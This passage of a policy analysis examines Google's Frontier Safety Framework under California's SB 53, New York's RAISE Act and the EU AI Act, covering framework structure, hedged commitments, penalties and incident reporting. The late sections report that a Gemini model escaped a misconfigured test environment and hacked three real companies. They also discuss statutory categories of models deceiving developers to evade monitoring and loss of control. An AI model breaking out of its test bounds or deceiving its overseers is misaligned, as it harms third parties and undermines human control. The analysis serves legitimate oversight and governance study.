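There are fairly strong grounds to infer that the Frontier Safety Framework is the document these laws require. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Frontier Safety Framework fits that definition, and no other published Google document comes close. Frontier Risk also treats it as in part a legal document, and remarks that the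 clearer structure of version 3.1 helps outsiders understand how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. The post also notes that the text now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". That change would suit a statute whose duties depend on the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, though Google might have made it for many other reasons.

Google would gain little by telling the Attorney General that the Frontier Safety Framework was only a voluntary policy, because it would then have to produce another published document covering the ten required topics or admit that it had none.

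Because the definition refers to "protocols", Google might claim that its framework consists of several texts, such as version 3.1 and the published material it links to on the Secure AI Framework, Google's general approach to AI security. This could fill some gaps. But the act in substance requires "clear and conspicuous" publication, and a framework spread across pages that nobody has identified as part of it is hardly conspicuous. Google could settle the matter with a sentence on its website stating which texts make up the framework.

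### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI separated their legal duties from their voluntary policies. Anthropic did so first, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail such plans. Anthropic says its new Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

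OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is both OpenAI's frontier AI framework for California and the public summary of its framework for the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. It warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on computation thresholds.

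The first argument for two documents is that one written for a statute can follow its terms precisely. OpenAI, for instance, includes among its loss-of-control risks autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 lists such conduct as one of the causes of catastrophe, and Google has no domain for it. A document written for the statute can still be inaccurate. OpenAI gives the casualty figure as more than 50 fatalities, although California also counts serious injuries. An earlier sentence makes up for this by adopting the act's own definition.

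Liability matters more. A developer that breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework risks a civil penalty, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) puts at up to $1 million per violation. A finding that it broke a safety law would matter more to Google than the fine, which is trivial for a company of its size. A company with only one document therefore has a reason to leave out any promise it isn't sure it can keep. If it has two, it can put its firm promises in one and its ambitions in the other.

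In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI placed in the "high" cybersecurity category of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It published the separate legal framework less than four months later. There is no public evidence that the dispute prompted the change, but it would have given any company watching a reason to prefer a narrower legal text.

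GovAI researchers have argued the other side. Frontier Risk tentatively welcomed Google's single document, in line with an earlier post arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate documents.

The best argument for a single document is that it makes the company legally accountable for the policy it advertises. A company with two documents can win praise for the ambitious one while being legally bound only by the more modest one. A single document also gives staff one standard to follow and lets outsiders find the company's promises in one place.

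A company's compliance framework and its own safety policy can diverge, as Anthropic's did. On 24 February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, the new version no longer implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also changed protection against theft by the most capable states from Anthropic's own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, and removed radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic had listed both risks in December when it described the compliance framework, so someone who read only one of the documents could be mistaken about which risks Anthropic tracks.

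In December Anthropic had also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such commitments later. But the act does this only for commitments in a company's SB 53 framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy was not Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so the act's rule on justifying changes did not apply to it. Still, Anthropic revised the policy openly and explained its reasons at length. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, came to see the revision more favourably because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that a company won't honour.

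A single document would not have prevented the revision, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. A company with two documents still can't write whatever it likes in the voluntary one. The act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable. The practical difference between one document and two is therefore smaller than either side might suggest. It is whether the company must keep its ambitious promises until it changes them, and give reasons when it does.

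That is still worth having, and Google's choice of a single document seems the better one. But version 3.1 shows a drawback. The text is detailed on capability levels, which Google's researchers care about, and thin on incidents and governance, which the law also requires. Frontier Risk favours one document but would also like Google to make firmer commitments on external review. These two positions are in tension, because each such commitment would be enforceable against Google, while a rival with two documents could make the same promise in its voluntary policy at much less legal risk.

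Google could help readers without splitting the framework by adding a one-page annex that lists the ten topics and the section that addresses each. Google's lawyers could also use the annex to quickly find topics the framework doesn't cover in enough detail.

### Giving reasons for a change

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The act doesn't define "material", but adding a new class of threshold and raising the recommended security level surely qualify. If the Frontier Safety Framework is Google's SB 53 framework, Google had until about 17 May 2026 to justify the changes in version 3.1.

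Google published the modified text at once, but its justification for the changes is harder to find. Only one of the six entries for version 3.1 in the change log (section 5.3) gives a purpose: Google raised the recommended security for the three misuse CCLs "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". The others, such as those on TCLs and the glossary, only record what Google did. The log has only dates for versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, though SB 53 was not in force when Google published them.

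Google could reply that it gives its reasons elsewhere, since the statute doesn't require them to be in a change log. In section 1.2 it explains that TCLs are meant to capture significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability, which is a good justification for introducing them. Adding a glossary needs no explanation. Google also added a short passage on the new version to its September 2025 blog post.

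This defence is weaker for some changes than for others. Google merged misalignment with machine learning R&D, which changed how it classifies one of the most disputed risks in the field, but did not adequately justify the merger. Frontier Risk, written by a specialist who had read the document closely, offers only a guess that Google did it "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models". The log also omits the switch from "risk acceptance criteria" to "risk acceptance determination". If the switch reflects a real change in how Google accepts risk, it is material and needs an explanation, and if it is only an edit, Google could have said so in one line.

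Judging by the log, Google partly complied with the rule. Any breach is minor, because most of the changes made the framework stronger and the public has little reason to demand an explanation for improvements. The habit of listing changes without explaining them matters more than this instance, because the rule exists mainly for cases in which a company lowers a standard and readers need to know why.

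OpenAI has written the duty into its own framework, promising to publish a changelog with "changes and justifications for material updates" within 30 days. Google promises in section 5.1 that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review each updated version. It does not promise to publish its reasons, though the statute still requires it to.

### Risk summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

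SB 53's rules on internal use also require a large developer to send OES a summary of each assessment it makes of whether using its own frontier models internally could lead to catastrophe. The public can read the framework but not these summaries, which are the rules' other main product. The developer must send them every three months unless it tells OES in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule.

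OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the act exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 OES will publish a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, which won't cover the internal-use assessments. The act also allows OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Google has sent any summaries or what schedule it chose. On the default schedule, counting from January 2026, the third would have been due around the end of September.

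Google's framework affects how much OES receives, because Google must summarise its assessments and the framework determines when it makes them. In version 3.1, regular assessments of internal use begin when a model reaches the stealth TCL. Google has concluded that background checks and access restrictions are enough protection against misuse by its own staff, so it plans no further safeguards there. A developer that assesses internal risks less often will have less to summarise. The act guards against abuse of this by requiring the framework to describe how the developer assesses internal risk, and Google would violate the act if it failed to carry out the assessments it describes.

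Google calls these assessments "periodic" but gives no interval. It doesn't mention OES or any regular report to a government. The closest passage is section 5.2, where Google "aim[s] to share" information with the authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. California's duty is broader because it also covers assessments that find no serious problem. This is sensible, since a regulator needs to see routine results to know what is normal.

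Under version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes similar information in a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover internally used models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund judge the contents "broadly consistent" with what SB 53 requires companies to send California each quarter. Frontier Risk suggests that Google could publish such reports too. If Google already writes the summaries for OES, it has done much of the work, although it would need to remove details that could help an attacker.

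### What New York adds

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats the core of SB 53. From 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer must have a published framework and follow it, under essentially the same definitions as in California. A framework that satisfied California should therefore meet most of New York's requirements, and Google has no obvious need to write a second one. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has also inspired a similar law in Illinois. As more states follow, writing a separate document for each would soon make little sense.

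New York's law will let a second attorney general sue over the same text, and the gaps in version 3.1 will become gaps under two laws. *California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act Mark the New Frontier*, a guide from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, puts New York's deadline for reporting an incident at 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A company can hardly meet a three-day deadline without a settled procedure, so the thin passage on incidents is the part of the framework that most needs work before January.

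New York's main addition is a registration requirement, which California lacks. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. Once Google appears on the public list of filers, an official, a journalist or a competitor could ask which document is the framework that such a developer must have, and Google would find it awkward not to answer. Registration does not improve a framework or require anyone to check it, and the state does not license the models.

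New York therefore requires Google only to file the statement. For both states, it would be wise for Google to name the Frontier Safety Framework as its statutory framework, describe how it identifies and handles incidents, commit to a review before any extensive internal use, and say who can stop a release. None of this requires new thresholds or research.

Google has so far published a new version every seven to nine months. If it keeps to that pace, the next one will appear between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. Changes on this scale would be a material modification, so Google would again have 30 days to publish its reasons.

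## Hedged wording and enforceable promises

California can penalise Google for failing to follow its own framework, and New York will be able to from January. The choice of "will", "may" or "aim to" in a sentence of version 3.1 therefore affects what the states can enforce.

### What version 3.1 promises

Google DeepMind mixes firm promises, conditional ones and escape clauses, sometimes in the same paragraph.

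| Wording | Examples from version 3.1 | What a regulator would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | The framework "will be reviewed at least once a year". External releases of a model at a misuse level "take place only after" the governance function accepts the residual risk. Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of a model at the stealth TCL | Google did not do it |
| Conditional | "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". Google "seek[s] to apply appropriate scaffolding" when it tests a model. It "aim[s] to share" information about a dangerous model with the authorities | The condition applied, and Google did not act or did not try |
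| Escape clause | Security must reach the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Recommended levels "may be adjusted if our understanding of the risks changes". Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release | Google missed the standard and did not properly use the alternative |

The promises often have several conditions. Google must judge that a model poses a material, unmitigated danger and that telling governments would make frontier AI safer, and even then it only aims to tell them. It could decide not to tell them about a model at a CCL without breaking this promise, as long as it believed its safeguards were good enough.

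Some of the firmly worded sentences are also weaker than they look. The framework doesn't state an interval for its "periodic" assessments, so one every three years might qualify. The rule on external releases requires a review before the release, but the reviewers decide what counts as acceptable.

Version 3.1 also contains plain statements of fact. Google says that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" and that responsibilities for risk "are clearly defined and allocated". These statements can be false even though they don't promise any future action.

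Google says its framework is flexible because it rests on "early and evolving research". That justifies some of the hedging, since a firm promise to run a particular test could oblige Google to keep running it after researchers had found a better one. But it is a poor reason to hedge the promise to warn governments, because new research would hardly change the case for telling them about an unmitigated danger.

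### The two duties in SB 53

SB 53 regulates both what a company does and what it says. A large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. The ban is not limited to official documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

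A statement is exempt if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a Google executive says that every Gemini model at a CCL has a safety case, and one does not, the exception should protect her statement if she had checked and a team had misled her. It might not if she sincerely believed the statement but had asked nobody. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that late amendments added this exception and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

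Most of the evidence about a breach would be inside the company, so the act also protects some whistleblowers. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share their reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. If a warning had reached the directors, the company would struggle to claim that a later statement contradicting it was made in good faith.

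### Does the law reward vagueness?

The case that SB 53 encourages vague frameworks has four steps:

1. The law enforces what a company promises.
2. Hedged text promises little.
3. Hedging therefore lowers a company's legal exposure.
4. So the law rewards companies for being vague.

SB 53 enforces the promises a company makes in its framework, but it also requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics. Failing to publish a compliant framework is a separate violation. If Google replaced its 20 pages with the sentence "we manage severe risks as appropriate", it would have almost no specific promises to break, but publishing that sentence as its framework would itself violate the law. The required topics therefore limit how vague a framework can be, but only slightly, since a short description of each may be enough.

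The EU Code sets a higher standard by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers and explain in advance how they will use them. A framework that leaves everything to later judgment does not meet that standard, even if the company follows it exactly.

Hedged wording mostly promises little about future conduct, but even "as needed" commits Google to something. If Google's experts concluded in writing that they needed outside help to judge a model, and managers refused it to save time, Google would have trouble arguing that the need had not arisen. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which might make a judge less willing to accept a reading that makes a framework meaningless. No court has yet decided how far that requirement extends.

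Hedging also does not protect statements of fact. If responsibilities at Google were unclear, the sentence saying that they are "clearly defined" could violate the ban on misleading statements, even with qualifications around it.

Hedging clearly lowers a company's legal exposure under the duty to comply. If a company says it "will" consult outside experts before every release, skipping one consultation breaks the promise, whereas "may" leaves it free to skip them all. The effect of hedging under the ban on misleading statements is less certain. A vague claim is harder to disprove than a precise one, but a vague assurance of strong safety can mislead people by sounding like more than it is.

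The law encourages vague wording only if vagueness does not hurt developers as much in other ways. The law firm Steptoe lists lost goodwill among AI users as a possible consequence of non-compliance, and a framework can damage a company's reputation without breaking any law. Frontier Risk criticised Google's governance section, and the Future of Life Institute faulted Google DeepMind and four other developers for unclear decision authority.

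These criticisms probably do Google little harm, because few people read a company's safety framework before choosing its chatbot or cloud service. Concern for reputation may even make the problem worse. A company that withdraws a promise tends to attract more criticism than one that never made it, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that vague wording is safer from the start. Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, drew scrutiny because people could compare the new text with the old.

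On balance, the argument is right about voluntary detail under the two state laws. Once Google has written enough to cover the ten topics, each further firm promise adds legal risk without any legal benefit. Google could still have good reasons outside SB 53 to make such promises, such as giving its staff clear instructions or earning the trust of large customers.

California accepted this weakness when it chose a lighter law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes SB 53 as Senator Scott Wiener's attempt to rely on transparency instead of direct mandates on how companies operate. Fixed safety standards would give companies less to gain from careful drafting, but legislators would have to write them for a technology that changes every few months. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a solution to that problem,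 because it is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Vague frameworks especially undermine that aim, since nobody can learn whether a precaution works if the company never says what it is.

### Three hypothetical breaches

Google's next annual review of its framework is due by 17 April 2027, counting from the publication of version 3.1. Outsiders might not notice if Google missed it, because a review can leave the text unchanged. But Google says that corporate governance bodies examine the assessment, so a real review should leave minutes or a report. If the Attorney General obtained the company's records and found neither, the breach would be fairly easy to prove.

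Google's promise of a yearly review gives the Attorney General a clearer route to a penalty than SB 53's own requirement of one. The law's penalty section lists failures to publish or transmit compliant documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow one's own framework, but not missed reviews. The fine for a missed review would probably be small, because its size depends on the severity of the violation.

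Google would commit a more serious breach if it released a model at a CCL without a safety case. Version 3.1 requires one for any such release, even a small one to trusted testers. If Google's records showed that its staff had judged the model to be at a CCL and released it without a safety case, California would have a strong legal case. Any public claim by Google that it had followed its framework could be a second violation.

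The claim becomes much harder to prove if Google never concluded that the model had reached the CCL. The cyber CCL, for example, requires "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that Google had misread its own tests, and Google could call experts to defend its reading. Even a very thin safety case might defeat the claim, because version 3.1 sets no minimum standard for one.

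Suppose a model reaches the cyber CCL and Google protects its weights only at RAND's level 2, not the recommended 2+. This is the hardest breach to prove, because under the escape clause Google complies if it has judged its security adequate on other grounds, such as what competitors do. The Attorney General could win by showing that nobody at Google had made that judgment before the release. If Google could produce a dated memo with a plausible reason, the claim would probably fail, even if most security experts disagreed with the memo.

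The result could be different if Google had publicly told customers that it protected the model at level 2+. California could then ask whether that was true and whether Google had reasonable grounds for saying it. What 2+ requires is debatable, but Google would have trouble defending the claim if it had added nothing to level 2.

The three cases suggest that SB 53 works best when Google has promised a step that leaves a record, and worst when it has promised a result that only Google measures. Of the three, a missed review is the easiest to prove but the least dangerous. Weak security around a model that can help with major cyberattacks could lead to far more damage, yet it might not violate Google's framework.

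### The first disputes

The first public allegation under SB 53 was against OpenAI and depended on an unclear condition. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to the Midas Project, the model's "high" cybersecurity rating required special protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before release.

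OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and the judgment of internal experts.

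OpenAI's reading may be correct, but publishing it alongside the model was a weak way to settle the matter. Whether OpenAI owed anything further depends on how the framework's disputed wording is read. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI owed nothing more. But if the report narrowed the conditions for applying the safeguards, it changed the framework in substance, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a materially modified framework with its reasons for the change.

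The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty case over the model appears to have followed. The episode partly supports the argument about vagueness, because unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence it would not have had if the wording had been clear. But OpenAI still faced the accusation, which Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

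In California's first major lawsuit over frontier AI safety, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Both allegations resemble the duties in SB 53, but the state's two claims rest on older and more general law. They are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that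 all the major AI laboratories have found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The choice of law helps the state by letting it seek remedies beyond the civil penalty in SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so a company that removes every firm promise from its framework could still face a similar suit over assurances it has given elsewhere.

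No public action by California against Google over its framework has come to light. But when Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI before the lawsuit, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentioned broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California law.

Google does face a private complaint, which four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed in November 2026 against it, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI's July breakout and four other incidents, which the cited news reports attribute to OpenAI or Anthropic. Its introduction cites against Google a Google DeepMind paper warning that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy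 humanity".

Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. Steptoe notes that the act gives only whistleblowers a private right to sue. Plaintiffs might argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but a court would have to decide whether they can sue on that basis despite SB 53's limit.

The groups' use of Google's research gives companies a reason to say less about danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made a similar point about the law's ban on misleading statements, arguing that silence about catastrophic risk is probably safest. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce that fear. A large developer also can't stay silent in the documents that SB 53 requires, though it can still cancel an interview or decide not to publish a paper.

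### Maximum penalties

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. The EU maximum of 3 percent would therefore be:

0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

This assumes that the Commission counts the whole group's revenue, nearly all of which comes from Google.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What Google would have to do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Break its own framework, make a forbidden statement, or fail to publish or report as required |
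| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Governor Hochul announced when she signed the act | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher: about $12.1 billion for Alphabet | Break the Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as sought from OpenAI | Engage in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |

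The $1 million fine under SB 53 equals about 80 seconds of Alphabet's revenue, so it gives the company almost no financial reason to obey the law or to hedge its wording. An official finding of a breach and months of handing internal documents to investigators are stronger deterrents. The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers separately, one defendant could owe $250 million.

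The maximum EU fine is about 12,000 times the Californian one, although the Commission has not yet fined any model provider under these rules and might not come near the maximum. Hedged wording offers Google little protection from an EU fine, because the Commission would ask whether Google had assessed and reduced systemic risk, not just whether it had kept its promises. A vague framework would make it harder for Google to show that it had assessed and reduced that risk.

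Google therefore has a small incentive to keep its wording vague for the American states and potentially a much larger one to be precise for the EU. It can respond to both by giving the AI Office the details in confidence and keeping the published framework vague, which would leave researchers, customers and everyone else without those details.

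## Incidents that must be reported

California, New York and the EU each require developers to report certain events to the authorities, however cautiously they word their frameworks. Each defines the events, names a recipient and sets a deadline, none of which Google's framework does.

### Critical safety incidents in California

In SB 53 the California Legislature lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

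- **Theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

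One broken arm counts as bodily injury, whereas a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But some alarming events fall outside the definition because they injure no one. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Google's best model, Google would not have to report the theft to California until it hurt someone or led to a catastrophe.

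SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines an incident slightly more broadly, so the theft of weights also counts if it only damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition, so deception is the only kind of incident for which it can require a warning before any harm has occurred.

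Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident even if the model isn't on the market. For example, lending a model to a contractor for testing isn't "deployment", but a critical safety incident during the test would still be reportable. The report can be short. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of the model.

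### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

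Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, starting when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

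The EU definition covers much more than California's list. If a man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged him, his death could be a serious incident in the EU, because the chatbot may have contributed to it indirectly. In California it would probably not be reportable, since nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and one death does not count as a catastrophe under the state's law.

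The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights, even by the model itself. This deadline is separate from the one for damage to property, which suggests that companies are expected to report a serious breach even if it leads to none of the outcomes in the Act's definition. The definition doesn't mention breaches, however, so one could argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of those outcomes.

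The Code requires a fuller report than California does. A signatory must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. In California a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

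### New York's narrower definition and faster clock

New York originally required developers to report "safety incidents". The National Law Review lists among them the theft, escape or inadvertent release of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. An incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not need to have occurred. Under that rule, the foreign intelligence service's theft would very likely have been reportable at once.

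The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced its earlier term with "critical safety incident" and copied California's four kinds of incident. This removed most of the Act's requirements to report events that have not yet hurt anyone.

New York's RAISE Act kept a much shorter deadline than California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call provisions such as this one a "marked departure" from California's law.

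New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Google's engineers saw convincing evidence on a Monday morning, the report would be due on Thursday morning, even if a committee planned to discuss the evidence the following week. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The act doesn't define that word, so a company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

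| Rule | Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, normal rule | OES | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, normal rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Discovering that the incident poses this risk | 24 hours |
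| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, if appropriate, national authorities | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Same | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | Same | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | Same | Same | 15 days |
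| Google's framework, version 3.1 | "Appropriate government authorities" | Google's own assessment that a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | None |

Either state may accept reports made under a federal rule in place of its own, if that rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of the federal report.

### Incidents in Google's framework

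Google DeepMind mentions the "reporting of incidents" only in passing, as something it learns from. It isn't clear whether these are reports that Google sends to authorities or receives from users and staff. The glossary has no entry for "incident".

In the framework's disclosure clause, Google makes a hedged promise to warn governments about a dangerous model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL). That promise depends on what a model can do, while the incident rules in all three regimes depend on what has happened.

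The clause and the incident rules therefore overlap very little. If Google found that an unreleased model had reached the cyber CCL and that its safeguards didn't work, the clause could apply even though no incident had occurred. If Google lost control of a model below every CCL and this injured one person, California would require a report, but the clause would not apply.

The information differs too. Under the clause, Google may share the model's characteristics, its test results and plans to reduce the risk. These would help a government judge a dangerous model, but an official dealing with an accident would first want to know what happened, when, and whether it was still going on.

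Google probably has an internal procedure for reporting incidents, and its staff could follow the legal deadlines without having them in the framework. None of the three regimes requires Google to publish its reports or the names of the people who write them. An internal procedure is probably enough in the EU but not in California, where the published framework itself has to cover incidents.

New York's wording is stricter than California's. Google's framework will have to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" incidents, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Google's few remarks on incidents are very hard to read as the detailed description New York requires.

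New York will also require Google to give the state a point of contact for official inquiries and two substitutes. Naming these people doesn't show how news of an incident reaches them.

### The Gemini incident of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an Israeli contractor that assesses AI models for several developers, ran the test, which involved a fictional company. A configuration error gave the model internet access, and a real company had the same name as the fictional one, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Over several runs, Gemini entered that company's systems and those of two others, using login details it had guessed or found online.

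Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google did not name the companies or the model, but said the model was not its latest.

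Irregular had told Google about the problem in late July. It told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at the same time, because their models had been involved in breaches with the same cause. The four developers then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, and Google was last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

#### Was it reportable?

California's SB 53 almost certainly does not require these breaches to be reported. Google says they did not harm the companies, and nothing public suggests they injured anyone or exposed the model's weights. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophe, but nothing suggests these breaches came near the required scale of harm.

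The deception rule comes closest to applying, because leaving a test environment could be seen as subverting the developer's controls. But the rule requires deception aimed at the developer, and the public accounts describe a model using an opening that Irregular had left by mistake. The exception for evaluations would not have helped Google much, because Irregular had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not whether Gemini would deceive Google.

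New York's law was not yet in force. Its amended definition would lead to the same result as California's, but the original definition might not have. A test environment with an unintended route to real companies is arguably a critical failure of technical controls, and a model breaking into three of those companies unsupervised is at least some evidence of a greater danger.

The case for reporting the breaches is strongest in the EU. If they were serious, they fit the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. Google could argue that three short intrusions without damage were not serious, and that the Act's definition requires a harmful outcome. Much depends on facts Google has not disclosed, such as where the companies are and whether their systems held personal data. If the systems held data on people in the EU, the intrusions might also have violated data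 protection rules, which protect a fundamental right.

It is also unsettled whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. Given its commitments in the Code, Google would have been prudent to send the AI Office at least a short report, but the public facts don't show that it had to.

#### When the clock would have started

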